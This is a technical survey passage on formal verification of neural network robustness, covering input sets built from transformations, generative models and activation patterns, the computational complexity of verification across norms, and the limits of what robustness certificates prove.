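Durand and colleagues read these results as evidence that the networks are fragile, but some of the failures may come from the method. Their verifier is complete only for the set between the lines, so a counterexample may be an image that no camera position produces. They also seem to have verified each range as a whole instead of splitting it. For yaw on digits, the certified share falls from 76% at 1 degree to 0% at 10, and verifying smaller pieces separately might recover some of that loss. On traffic signs, 178 queries also timed out.

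Turning the camera brings in areas that the original photograph did not show, and how these areas are filled affects the result. For yaw of up to 2.5 degrees, 34% of the small photos were certified when the areas were filled with black, and 42% when they were filled with a mirror image of the photograph.

A real scene may also contain several objects that move separately. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) considers input sets in which several transformations act on several objects in one view.

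### Sets that a generative model produces

Some changes to an image, such as snow on a road sign or a different person's handwriting, have no known formula, but a generative model can approximate them. Its *decoder* G turns a short list of numbers z, the *latent code*, into an image, and nearby codes usually give similar images. The input set is every G(z) with z in a ball around a chosen code, and the verifier works on the decoder and the classifier joined into one network.

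A toy decoder for the small network is G(z) = (ReLU(z), ReLU(−z)), with z between −1 and 1. Here u = |z|, so A − B is at least 0.5, and the triangle relaxation proves this bound exactly. The certificate covers two line segments, from the origin to (1, 0) and to (0, 1). It does not apply to (0.8, 0.8), where the network predicts B, because this decoder never makes both inputs positive. If both can be positive in real inputs, the proof is still correct but does not rule out a prediction of B for those inputs.

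The starting image can fall outside the set too. No code produces (0.3, 0.1), so a user who started with that input would get a certificate for a slightly different one. A latent radius also depends on how the decoder scales its codes. If we replace z with 2z inside the decoder, the same images correspond to half the radius, so certified radii from two decoders are not comparable.

Hanspal and Lomuscio add an encoding head to the network and verify changes of 3D view in its latent space. Durand and colleagues describe this related method as very efficient but point out that it modifies the network.

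### Boxes that grow until they touch the boundary

So far, someone has chosen the set and the verifier has tested it, but the network's behaviour can also determine the set. In the small network, u is 1 at the point (0.5, 0.5), and an l-infinity ball centred there reaches the boundary with B at a radius of 0.25. The other boundary, at u = −1.5, is much further away, so a box that extends 0.25 upwards and 1.25 downwards in each coordinate is just as safe and has nine times the ball's area.

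*Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle guided Numerical Optimization* (2023) presents MaRVeL, a system that searches for such boxes in real networks. It alternates between a verifier and an optimiser that uses gradients to find directions in which the box can still grow. The resulting boxes were 5.1 times larger than those of earlier methods. On a two-dimensional dataset where the optimum is known, their average diameter was 93% of the optimum, compared with 26% for earlier methods.

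A box with its own range for each input takes no more work to verify than an l-infinity ball, since the last step of bound propagation has the same form. But the largest box is not unique. For the small network, many boxes touch both boundaries, some long in x1 and others long in x2, and the result depends on which direction the search expands the box in first.

### Certified balls and unseen data

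Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, asked whether results for balls around known images apply to new ones. They measured the l-infinity distance between every two handwritten digits with the same label. For every digit, the smallest distance was well above 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 competition. One test image of a 1 was 0.5294 from the closest training image, while an image that the network mistook for an 8 was 0.2 from that training image. A ball around the training image large enough to include the test image would therefore contain a counterexample.

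This isn't surprising, since the l-infinity distance depends only on the pixel that differs most. Moving a pen stroke by one pixel can turn a black pixel white, which is the largest distance possible. They found that certified balls around the training images covered 0% of the test images. Certificates for a fixed list of images therefore provide almost no direct information about the next image, although the measurements are only for digits and one can still put a new ball around each input as it arrives.

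### Sets defined by which neurons are on

Geng and colleagues propose defining the input set by the states of the network's neurons. A *neural activation pattern* requires some ReLUs to be on and others to be off, and leaves the rest free. The input set contains every input that produces this pattern. To find a pattern for the digit 1, they run all its training images through the network and include each ReLU that is in the same state for at least a fraction δ of them.

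Lowering δ adds more neurons to the pattern, so fewer images match all of it. The table shows how many test images match the pattern for the digit 1.

| δ | Images of a 1 that match, of 1,135 | Images of other digits that match |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

With δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that no input anywhere in the input space can match the pattern and get a label other than 1. This certificate covers 84% of the test images of a 1 (the abstract wrongly gives this figure for the whole dataset). Marabou also proved that no input can match the patterns of two different digits.

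Activation patterns suit verifiers because they fix the phases of many ReLUs in advance, which leaves the verifier fewer splits to make. But a pattern also has to separate the classes, and the patterns in the small network don't. The boundary between A and B is at |u| = 1.5, while the ReLUs switch at u = 0, so the pattern "first ReLU on, second off" includes inputs of both classes.

When verification fails on a pattern alone, we can intersect the pattern with an l-infinity ball. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* tests this on seven digit images for which the competition's queries had counterexamples. With patterns at δ = 0.99 added, all seven could be verified at radius 0.05 and six at radius 0.3. The patterns exclude the known counterexamples, so the proofs cover less of each ball and don't mean that the networks became more robust.

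### Dropping neurons from the pattern

Each neuron in a pattern restricts the set of inputs, so removing unnecessary neurons gives a larger set. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) drop each neuron in turn and restore it if the proof fails. One pass is enough because dropping more neurons only enlarges the set, so a proof that fails without a certain neuron will still fail later. This takes up to one verifier call per neuron, which is too slow for large networks.

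Known counterexamples can make some of these calls unnecessary. Suppose a verified pattern for four neurons is (on, off, free, on) and a counterexample produces (on, off, on, off). The two differ only at the fourth neuron, so dropping that neuron's constraint would make the pattern include the counterexample, and no call is needed to check it. For VGG-19, a large image classifier, only estimates based on counterexamples were practical, and the resulting patterns have no certificate.

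In a head-on encounter in the aircraft benchmark, the inputs for which the correct advisory is "weak left" form an irregular region, which affects how much of the class each kind of set can cover.

| Verified set | Share of the region covered |
|---|---|
| l-infinity balls around three reference points | 4.23% |
| A separate pattern for each of the three points | 7.64% |
| One pattern shared by the three points | 10.61% |
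| One pattern learned from the whole region | 26.36% |
| The same pattern after dropping neurons | 32.43% |

The last two patterns use far more data than the balls do, so the fairest comparison is between 4.23% and 10.61%. Even the largest set leaves two thirds of the region uncertified.

### Can anyone read an activation pattern?

A user can understand "every pixel changes by at most 0.05" or "the image turns by at most 5 degrees" without inspecting the network, but not a specification that lists 300 neurons, which also becomes useless when someone retrains the network. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) contrasts such neuron-based specifications with its own, which it derives for computer systems from reference algorithms. Experts can check the derived specifications against what they know and apply them to other networks.

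Geng and colleagues reply that the alternative is unrealistic, because if we could write down in pixels what makes an image a 1, we wouldn't need to train a network to recognise one. They also argue that smaller patterns are easier to interpret, although they leave the meaning of individual neurons to future work.

The reply explains why people might accept such sets, but it doesn't make their contents easier to understand. Checking whether a given image belongs to a set is easy and takes one run of the network and a comparison of its neurons with the pattern. Finding out what else belongs is much harder. The 2023 paper reports that the sets contain "garbage" images as well as good ones, and at δ = 1.00, eight images of other digits match the pattern for a 1. If the network confuses two kinds of image internally, a pattern built from its neurons can confuse them too, and a proof over that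 set will not reveal this.

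## Do the objective and the input set change the worst-case complexity?

For ReLU networks in general, the objective and the input set mostly don't change the worst-case complexity. Verification is hard even when the objective is a single margin, the network has one hidden layer and the input set is any of the usual norm balls. For narrower classes of functions, the shape of the input set matters a great deal, but which shapes make the problem easy depends on the objective.

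### P, NP and coNP

Complexity theory studies how the running time of the best algorithm grows with the length of the question. The length of a verification question is the number of digits needed to write down the weights, the input set and the property. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time is at most some fixed power of that length. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that such an algorithm can answer.

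A question is in NP if every "yes" has a short *witness*, evidence that we can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" has one. A question is *NP-hard* if we can translate every question in NP into it in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every question in NP. An NP-hard question that is in NP is *NP-complete*. The terms coNP-hard and coNP-complete are defined the same way for coNP. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard question has a polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

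"Is there a counterexample?" and "Does the property hold?" always have opposite answers, so if the first question is NP-complete, the second is coNP-complete. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but unless NP equals coNP, some true properties have no short proof in any format. A branch-and-bound proof that lists millions of parts is therefore not always a sign of a poor verifier.

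### The witness is a pattern of ReLUs

Katz and colleagues (2017) gave the first proof that finding a counterexample is NP-complete, using the counterexample itself as the witness that a property is violated. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found a gap in that proof. A counterexample is a list of real numbers, and the proof did not guarantee that any counterexample could be written with polynomially many digits.

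The on/off pattern of the ReLUs can serve as the witness, and it takes one bit per ReLU. Fixing this pattern makes the network linear, so we can check the witness by solving one linear program if the input set and the violation are also linear. When the violation is an "or" of several conditions, the witness also specifies which one is true.

In the small network on the square, the witness for "B can catch A" is the pattern (on, off). Under this pattern, B ≥ A becomes u ≥ 1.5, and the linear program has a solution, such as (1, 1). On the diamond, the linear program has no solution for any of the four patterns.

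The argument also repairs the original proof, because any linear program with a solution has one whose numbers have few digits. It also shows that verification takes polynomial time if we cap the number of ReLUs, since we can then try every activation pattern. If the verifier has already worked out the phases of the stable ReLUs, only the unstable ones count towards the cap.

### One margin is enough

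*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) shows that verifying a single margin is hard even for a network with one hidden layer. The proof starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "X or not Y or Z", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause.

The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each of the n variables, and its output is

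f(x) = Σ |x_i − ½| − Σ ReLU(1 − the sum of the clause's three terms).

The first sum runs over the inputs and the second over the clauses. In each clause, x_i stands for a variable and 1 − x_i for its negation, so "X or not Y or Z" contributes ReLU(y − x − z). Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, and all the ReLUs fit in one hidden layer. The first sum is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. At such a point, each violated clause subtracts 1. The output can therefore reach n/2 exactly when the formula has a solution.

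We can turn this into an ordinary robustness query with two classes. The input set is the l-infinity ball of radius ½ around (½, …, ½). The rival class has logit f(x), and the reference class has the constant logit n/2 − ½. If each clause has three different variables, f is 0 at the centre, so the reference logit is higher there. If the formula has a solution, the rival logit exceeds the reference logit by ½ somewhere in the ball.

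If there is no solution, the rival's score is at least ½ lower everywhere. Rounding each input to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives values that violate some clause, which would subtract 1 from f. Moving the inputs away from the rounded values by a total of t can reduce that penalty by at most t, but it also lowers the first sum by t. So f never exceeds n/2 − 1. The problem is therefore hard even with only two classes and no ties or near-ties.

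Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem also stays NP-hard if every weight and constant in the network is one of only three values: zero, one negative number and one positive number.

The choice of box doesn't matter either. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove hardness for one hidden layer and one output over every input set that contains an open set, however small. For balls around the origin, this is because a network without bias terms satisfies f(λx) = λf(x) for every positive λ. If its output is positive anywhere, it is positive somewhere in every ball around the origin, in any norm. Changing the radius or the norm therefore doesn't affect how hard it is to decide whether the output can be positive.

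### Translating between norms and definitions

Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, applies the pattern argument to classification, standard and Lipschitz robustness, all defined earlier in this report. All three verification problems are in coNP when distance is measured in the l1 or l-infinity norm, because balls in these norms are linear sets.

Wurm also translates queries from one norm to another by adding layers in front of the network. Suppose we want to check the small network on the diamond, but our verifier accepts only squares. The new layers keep x1 and shrink x2 toward 0 until |x1| + |x2| is at most 1. They send (1, 1) to (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.8) to (0.5, 0.5), and they leave every point of the diamond unchanged. The extended network therefore produces the same set of outputs on the square as the original does on the diamond.

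The same idea translates l1 and l-infinity queries into queries for any other lp norm with p ≥ 1. For example, to go from a box of radius r to an l2 ball of radius r, the layers can limit each input's change to r/n and then multiply it by n. So an l2 ball is at least as hard as a box or a diamond in the worst case. The translation is unattractive in practice because going from l1 takes n extra layers, which is 784 for a small digit image.

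Classification robustness and standard robustness are equally hard in the l-infinity norm, because Wurm can translate each into the other in linear time. One direction is easy to see. Take

ReLU(B − A) + ReLU(C − A)

as the only output of the small network. It is zero wherever no rival is ahead of A, so requiring this output not to change at all is the same as requiring A to keep the lead, if ties are allowed. On the diamond it is always 0, and on the square it reaches 0.5 at (1, 1). In the other direction, a limit of δ on each output's change becomes a classifier whose reference logit is the constant δ and whose rivals are the changes themselves, once with each sign.

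### Is l2 robustness still in coNP?

Wurm warns that the coNP proof fails for norms such as l2, because the distance limit is no longer a linear constraint. For norms other than l1 and l-infinity, Wurm expects the problems to move towards the complexity class ∃ℝ, which consists of the problems that can be reduced in polynomial time to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That class contains NP and is probably much larger.

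This does not happen for classification robustness on an l2 ball. The witness is again the ReLU pattern, together with a rival class whose score equals or exceeds that of the original class. Once we fix both, every condition on x is linear except the limit on its distance from the centre. We can then find the point nearest the centre that meets the linear conditions and compare its squared distance with r².

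Finding the nearest point means minimising a convex quadratic function under linear constraints. *Extending Tardos's Theorem to Separable Convex Quadratic Programming* (2026) cites an algorithm by Kozlov, Tarasov and Khachiyan that solves such problems exactly in polynomial time, and the solution has only polynomially many digits. *Convex quadratic sets and the complexity of mixed integer convex quadratic programming* (2023) relies on the same algorithm. So l2 classification robustness is in coNP. Since the hardness result above also covers l2 balls, the problem is coNP-complete, like the l1 and l-infinity versions.

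In the small network, the pattern (on, off) and the rival B leave the constraint x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5. The point closest to the origin that satisfies it is (0.75, 0.75), at a squared distance of 1.125. This witness therefore fails for radius 1 but works for radius 1.1, whose square is 1.21.

*Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from geometry. Within a region where the activation pattern is constant, the decision boundary is flat and has a single point nearest to the input, so the difficulty comes from the number of regions.

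Wurm's warning still applies to standard robustness if the l2 norm also measures changes in the outputs. To find the largest output change, the verifier then has to maximise a convex quadratic function, and fixing the pattern doesn't make that easy. If the size of an output change is instead the largest change in any logit, the conditions are linear again and the argument for classification robustness works.

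### When the corners decide

The shape of the input set matters if the rival's logit minus the reference logit is a convex function of the input. Any point in a polytope is a weighted average of its corners, and a convex function's value at such an average is never larger than its largest value at the corners. This difference is therefore largest at a corner, so a verifier only has to run the network at each corner.

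With n inputs, an l1 ball has 2n corners and a box has 2ⁿ. For 784-pixel images, the l1 ball has 1,568 corners and the box has 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶. A computer can list all the corners of the l1 ball in seconds, but listing those of the box is infeasible.

The small network happens to be in this class, because B − A = |u| − 1.5 and C − A = −2.5 − u are both convex. At the four corners of the diamond, A leads B by 0.5 every time and leads C by at least 1.5. Those four runs are a complete proof, with no relaxation and no splitting. (With two inputs, the square has four corners too, so the advantage of the l1 ball appears only in higher dimensions.)

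Having 2ⁿ corners doesn't by itself make the box hard, since some other method might avoid checking them. A linear function over a box has a simple formula, after all. But for convex networks we can prove hardness with a graph problem. Take a graph with n nodes, give each node an input between −1 and 1, and let

f(x) = Σ |x_i − x_j|,

with one term for each edge. A network with one hidden layer computes this, using two ReLUs per edge and only positive output weights, so f is convex. At a corner of the box every input is 1 or −1, which splits the nodes into two groups, and each edge between the groups contributes 2. The maximum of f is therefore twice the largest number of edges that any split can cut. Finding that number is the *maximum cut* problem, which is NP-hard.

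On the l1 ball of radius 1, the same f is easy to maximize. At each corner, only one input is non-zero and f equals the number of edges at the corresponding node, so the maximum is the largest number of edges at any node. For a triangle, the maximum is 4 on the box and 2 on the l1 ball.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) finds the same contrast in Lipschitz constants. The paper studies *input-convex networks*, in which every weight after the first layer is zero or positive, so the output is convex at any depth. To compute the exact Lipschitz constant, the method uses 2n linear programs if the l1 norm measures changes to the input, and 2ⁿ if the l-infinity norm does. It uses linear programs because the network may be steepest far from any particular ball, so checking the corners of one ball isn't enough.

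The two results are closely related because, for a convex network without constants, the Lipschitz constant in a given norm equals the largest output on the unit ball of that norm. Froese and colleagues also cite a proof by Shenmaier that maximizing such a network with one hidden layer is NP-hard on the l2 ball. The problem is also NP-hard on the box but easy on the l1 ball.

Limits on pixel values can weaken this advantage, because intersecting an l1 ball with a box may create many more corners. For example, each corner of the convex hull of an l0 ball has up to t pixels at a limit, so with t = 5 and a 784-pixel image there may be about 8 × 10¹³ corners.

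The direction of the comparison matters even more than the norm. To prove that B always exceeds A, instead of that A always exceeds B, we minimise B − A. This function is convex, so minimising it is easy over all three balls. For a box, it takes a single linear program, in which the constraints h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z replace each ReLU, and this relaxation is exact. On the maximum-cut network, proving that B always exceeds A therefore takes polynomial time, although proving the reverse is NP-hard for the same weights and input set.

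### Quadratic classifiers

Classifiers that aren't neural networks show that the l1 ball is not always the easy one. A quadratic classifier computes

q(x) = Σ a_ij x_i x_j + Σ b_i x_i + c

and predicts one class if q is positive and the other if it is negative. The function may curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others.

On an l2 ball, maximising q is the *trust-region subproblem*, which trust-region optimisation methods solve at every step. The problem isn't convex, but it can be solved in polynomial time, and *A Second-Order Cone Based Approach for Solving the Trust-Region Subproblem* (Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan, 2016) rewrites it exactly as a convex problem. If q has only the terms a_ij x_i x_j, its maximum over the unit ball is the largest eigenvalue of the (symmetric) matrix of coefficients, or 0 if every eigenvalue is negative.

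Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019) point out in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* that checking the robustness of a quadratic classifier at one input is NP-hard when the input set is an l-infinity ball. Maximum cut also gives a quick proof of this. The sum of (x_i − x_j)² over the edges of a graph is a convex quadratic function, and its maximum on the box [−1, 1]ⁿ is four times the size of the largest cut.

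Awasthi and colleagues also give a fast algorithm that solves a semidefinite program and rounds the solution at random. With high probability, it either proves that the ball of radius r contains no counterexample or finds one within C√(log n) · r, where n is the number of inputs and C is a constant. The counterexample may therefore lie outside the ball. For 784 inputs, √(log n) is about 2.6. They argue that a much smaller factor is unlikely, because it would improve the best known approximation for a well-studied problem.

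General quadratic functions are also hard to optimise over l1 balls. *Trust Region Subproblem with a Fixed Number of Additional Linear Inequality Constraints* (2013) notes that optimising a quadratic function over a simplex is NP-hard, because the optimum can give the size of the largest set of nodes in a graph with no edge between them. For the l1 ball, one hard case is the sum of 2x_i x_j over the edges of a graph. Replacing each input with its absolute value never lowers this sum, so its maximum over the l1 ball is the same as over the simplex. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, that maximum is 1 − 1/ω, where ω is the size of the largest group of nodes that are all joined to each other. For a triangle, the maximum is 2/3, reached when each input is 1/3.

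The table collects these cases. "Easy" means that a polynomial-time algorithm finds the maximum, and "hard" means that finding it is NP-hard.

| Rival's logit minus reference logit | l1 ball | l2 ball | l-infinity ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Convex quadratic | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Any quadratic | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| Convex, one hidden layer of ReLUs | Easy | Hard | Hard |
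| Any network with one hidden layer of ReLUs | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The l-infinity ball is never easier than the others in this table, although most verifiers handle it best. Those verifiers work with linear bounds, and only the first row matters for minimising a linear bound.

Clipping can also make the l2 case hard. *Trust-Region Problems with Linear Inequality Constraints* (2013) explains that optimizing a quadratic function over the intersection of a ball and a box is NP-hard, because the box may lie entirely inside the ball, leaving only the box constraints. With a fixed number of extra linear constraints, the problem can still be solved in polynomial time, so it would remain easy for an image whose pixels are nearly all far from their limits. This reasoning doesn't cover a picture of a handwritten digit, where most pixels are black and therefore already at a limit.

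### What a small number of inputs buys

A network with few inputs and n ReLUs has far fewer than 2^n ReLU patterns. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each ReLU switches along a line in the plane. Ten lines divide the plane into at most 56 regions, so at most 56 of the 1,024 combinations of active and inactive ReLUs can occur. A thousand lines make at most 500,501 regions, and solving one linear program for each is manageable.

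A network with n inputs and k hidden layers of w ReLUs each has at most on the order of w^(kn) regions. In a 2026 paper, Froese and colleagues give an algorithm that lists them all layer by layer and solves linear programs on each. For fixed n and k, its running time is polynomial in the width, but the exponent grows quickly with n and k. The aircraft networks in the competition have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, so the bound is on the order of 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹, regions.

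This applies to some of the input sets from earlier sections. A change in brightness has one parameter, so the extended network has one input. An l0 ball with t changed pixels is a union of boxes, each with t free inputs. For fixed t and fixed depth, verification over the ball takes polynomial time, but for t = 5 the exponent is far too high for this to be practical.

A better algorithm would keep n out of the exponent of w. For example, its running time might be 2ⁿ · w², where the factor 2ⁿ is only about a thousand for ten inputs. Problems with such an algorithm are called *fixed-parameter tractable*. Froese and colleagues prove that verification is *W[1]-hard* in the number of inputs, even with one hidden layer, which is strong evidence that no such algorithm exists. Under a standard assumption about the difficulty of 3SAT, the exponent has to grow in proportion to n, so listing the regions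 is close to the best possible method.

Their proof uses networks with very few inputs to solve a hard graph problem. The nodes of a graph are divided into k groups, and the problem is to decide whether we can pick one node from each group so that all the picked nodes are joined to each other. The network has k inputs, one per group. Each node has a number, and the output rises by 1 for each input that equals the number of a node in its group. It rises by another 1 for each pair of inputs whose sum equals the sum of the two node numbers on an edge. The node numbers come from a list such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, in which all sums of two numbers are different, so a sum identifies its edge. With five groups, the maximum output is 15 if the picked nodes exist and at most 14 if they don't.

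Each extra hidden layer moves the problem up one level in a series of complexity classes, each probably harder than the last. If the depth is unlimited, verification is NP-hard even with a single input, because the digits of one number can encode many choices and a deep network can extract them layer by layer.

### Approximate answers and Lipschitz constants

Even a rough estimate of the worst margin is also hard to compute. Froese and colleagues show that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to approximate the maximum of a ReLU network over a polytope within any constant factor. Even an estimate within a factor of a million would reveal whether the maximum is positive, which is already hard to decide and is usually all that verification requires.

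Measuring the error in a margin as a factor is slightly odd, because adding a constant to one logit changes the ratio between two margins. But a fixed absolute error is no easier to guarantee. In the 3SAT network above, the worst margin is −½ if the formula has a solution and at least ½ if it doesn't. Multiplying the last layer by 1,000 widens the gap from at least 1 to at least 1,000, and with a large enough multiplier, an estimate within any fixed error is enough to distinguish the two cases.

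Computing Lipschitz constants is hard for related reasons. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the exact l2 constant is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, and Froese and colleagues extended this to every lp norm, including l1. Only special classes, such as input-convex networks, are exempt from this hardness.

With two hidden layers, even approximating the Lipschitz constant roughly is NP-hard. Adding a final ReLU to a network f with one hidden layer gives the output ReLU(f(x)). The Lipschitz constant of this new network is 0 if f is never positive and above 0 if f is positive somewhere, so any estimate that is correct to within a factor shows whether f is ever positive. Methods that certify a radius from an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant therefore have no guarantee, on networks in general, that the bound is close to the true constant. Designers of 1-Lipschitz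 networks avoid this problem by building the network to satisfy a chosen bound.

### Networks that run in a loop

A controller runs the same network repeatedly, and each output affects the next input. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies the simplest version, in which a network's output becomes its next input. The network has four inputs, four outputs and at most four ReLUs per hidden layer. The question is whether any starting point in one box ever leads to a point in another box.

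The answer depends on the limit on the number of steps:

| Limit on the number of steps | Complexity |
|---|---|
| A number T, where the length of the question grows with T itself | NP-complete |
| A number T, where the length grows only with the number of digits in T | NEXP-complete |
| No limit | Undecidable |

NEXP is like NP but allows witnesses of exponential length, and NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can correctly answer every instance of it, however long it runs.

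The proof builds a network that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Two of the network's four numbers store the machine's tape and state as digits in base 4, and the tape uses only the digits 1 and 3. Researchers had used this kind of encoding since the 1990s, but almost every point in a box is an invalid encoding. A verifier's input set includes these invalid points, and one of them might reach the target box by accident. No continuous function can move them all onto valid encodings without collapsing the box to a single point. Bournez and colleagues therefore use the fourth number to flag invalid encodings. It becomes positive as soon as the simulation reads an invalid digit and never returns to zero.

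They show that verifying a network that runs only once is NP-complete with at most four ReLUs per layer, so making a network narrow doesn't help if it may be deep. They also cover smooth activations such as tanh and the sigmoid, for which exact verification leads to equations that perhaps no algorithm can solve. If the query allows a small tolerance and excludes cases that fall just outside it, finding a counterexample is again NP-complete, with up to six neurons per layer.

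### Trained networks

All these hardness proofs construct networks that encode clauses, graphs or Turing machines. They show that no fast algorithm works for every network, unless P equals NP. They don't establish how long a given verifier needs for a given network, because NP-hardness describes how worst-case running time grows over an infinite family of questions.

The complexity classes are also too coarse to rank queries by difficulty. Robustness is coNP-complete on l1, l2 and l-infinity balls, whether the radius is 0.001 or 0.1, yet Kim and Luedtke's plain solver took very different times for different norms on the same network. The number of unstable ReLUs is usually more informative, because it limits how many activation patterns the verifier may have to try. The queries constructed in the hardness proofs have as many unstable ReLUs as the proof requires, while a small ball around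 a real image may leave most ReLUs stable.

Training can change how hard a network is to verify without changing its size. Salman and colleagues describe experiments by Tjeng and colleagues, who verified medium-sized networks exactly with a mixed-integer solver. The solver was fast on networks trained for robustness and much slower on normally trained ones. Xiao and colleagues trained networks specifically to make the solver faster, which somewhat reduced the networks' performance.

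## What does a certificate establish about the network?

A finished proof concerns one property of the outputs, one set of inputs and one mathematical model of the network. For the small network on the diamond, it shows that A's logit, when computed without rounding, is the largest for all real numbers x1 and x2 with |x1| + |x2| ≤ 1. The proof doesn't apply to (0.8, 0.8), which lies outside the diamond, or, strictly speaking, to a program that rounds its results. It also doesn't show that A is the right answer.

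Verifiers usually read a translation of the network into ONNX, a common exchange format, so their proofs apply to the translated network, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. ONNX has no formal definition of what each operation computes. When they checked, its documentation described convolution, the basic operation of image networks, in a single sentence without a formula. The proofs also don't cover anything outside the network, such as the camera or the software that resizes the image.

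### Stable or correct?

The reference class in a margin query can be the class the network predicts at the centre or the centre's true class. With either choice, a certificate shows that the prediction is *stable*. With the true class, it also shows that the prediction is correct at the centre. The prediction is correct throughout the ball only if every input there has the same true label.

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes three definitions of a successful attack. The network's output on the changed input may have to differ from its output on the original input, from the true label of the original, or from the true label of the changed input. The three definitions agree if the network classifies the original correctly and the change doesn't affect the true label.

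Robustness and correctness can conflict when the true label changes within the input set. Suppose the small network is always right, so that the true label changes from A to B at |u| = 1.5. On the square, a verifier reports (1, 1) as a counterexample, although B is the correct answer there. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) shows more generally that a classifier that is right everywhere can fail a test that compares its answers with the centre's label. When the ball grows to cover the whole input space, the classifier that does best on this test is a constant function, according to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023). Comparing each answer with the true label at the same input avoids this problem, but it requires a true label for every input in the ball, and nobody has a formula that gives these labels for images.

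Certified but wrong predictions are common. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) certifies the predicted class across whole test sets, using l2 balls and Lipschitz constants. The last column shows the share of inputs that were certified but misclassified, which is the share certified minus the share both certified and correct.

| Task | Correct | Certified | Certified and correct | Certified but wrong |
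|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.4% | 95.7% | 95.4% | 0.3% |
| Small photos | 57.7% | 46.1% | 36.0% | 10.2% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 83.1% | 86.2% | 75.4% | 10.8% |
| Particle physics, 2 classes | 71.9% | 82.9% | 62.7% | 20.2% |

The physics network misclassifies 28.1% of its inputs, and 72% of those misclassified inputs are certified. A paper that reports only the share of certified inputs can therefore make a poor classifier look good.

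An attacked input can also have a certificate. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider this a serious gap between what users expect and what they get. Suppose an attacker moves the small network's input from (0.7, 0.7), where it predicts A, to (0.9, 0.9), where it predicts B. The network predicts B everywhere within an l-infinity distance of 0.15 from the new input, and a verifier can certify this. We could conclude from the certificate that the original input gets the same label only if we knew that the attacker could not have moved it by 0.15 or more, since the original would then lie inside the certified ball. Here the attacker moved it by 0.2, so the original lies outside.

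### From one norm to another

A certificate for a set also covers every subset, so we can convert it to another norm by finding the largest ball of the new kind that fits inside the old one. For n inputs and a certified radius r, these are the radii covered:

| Certified ball, radius r | l1 radius covered | l2 radius covered | l-infinity radius covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | r | r/√n | r/n |
| l2 | r | r | r/√n |
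| l-infinity | r | r | r |

For other norms, a theorem stated by Cullen and colleagues gives the factor for converting a certified lp radius to an lq radius as the smaller of 1 and n^(1/q − 1/p).

Around the origin, the small network's l1 safe radius of 1.5 converts to 1.06 in l2 and 0.75 in l-infinity. These equal the true safe radii because all three balls first meet the boundary at (0.75, 0.75), where both inputs have changed equally. The l-infinity radius of 0.75, however, guarantees only 0.75 in l2 and l1, where the true radii are 1.06 and 1.5.

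The losses are much larger for images. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 inputs, and √3072 is about 55.4. An l2 certificate of radius 0.5 therefore covers an l-infinity radius of only 0.5/55.4 = 0.009, or 2.3/255. To cover the common l-infinity radius of 8/255, the l2 radius would need to be 1.74.

If one network has a certified accuracy of 60% for the l2 ball of radius 0.5 and another has 50% for the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255, we can't tell which is more robust, because neither ball contains the other. The l2 ball allows a change of 0.5 to a single colour value, 16 times what the l-infinity ball allows, but the corners of the l-infinity ball are outside the l2 ball, at an l2 distance of 1.74 from the centre. Radii in different units aren't directly comparable either. Murray gives the radius for the physics data in standardised units, so a radius of 0.1 there doesn't correspond to a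 change of 0.1 in a pixel.

Results for different input sets on the same network can sometimes be compared when one set contains the other. Murray also ran DeepPoly, a bound propagation method, on l-infinity boxes that fit inside the l2 balls. On pictures of clothing, the Lipschitz method certified 79.5% of inputs (counting only correct predictions) and DeepPoly 49.4%. Every certificate for a ball also covers the box inside it, so the Lipschitz method proved more. On the small photos, DeepPoly certified 41.3% and the Lipschitz method 36.0%, but DeepPoly had smaller sets to verify, so that result doesn't settle which method is better.

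### Do all the images in a ball deserve the same label?

Few users care about lp balls for their own sake. The usual argument is that a certificate is evidence of a good network because a small ball contains only changes that should not matter, and a good network ignores such changes. This assumes that every image in the ball should have the same label as the centre.

A classifier that assigns more than one label cannot be robust around every image once the radius is large enough. If pixels range from 0 to 1, the l-infinity ball of radius 0.5 around any image contains the uniform grey image. A classifier that was robust on all these balls would have to give every image the same label as the grey one.

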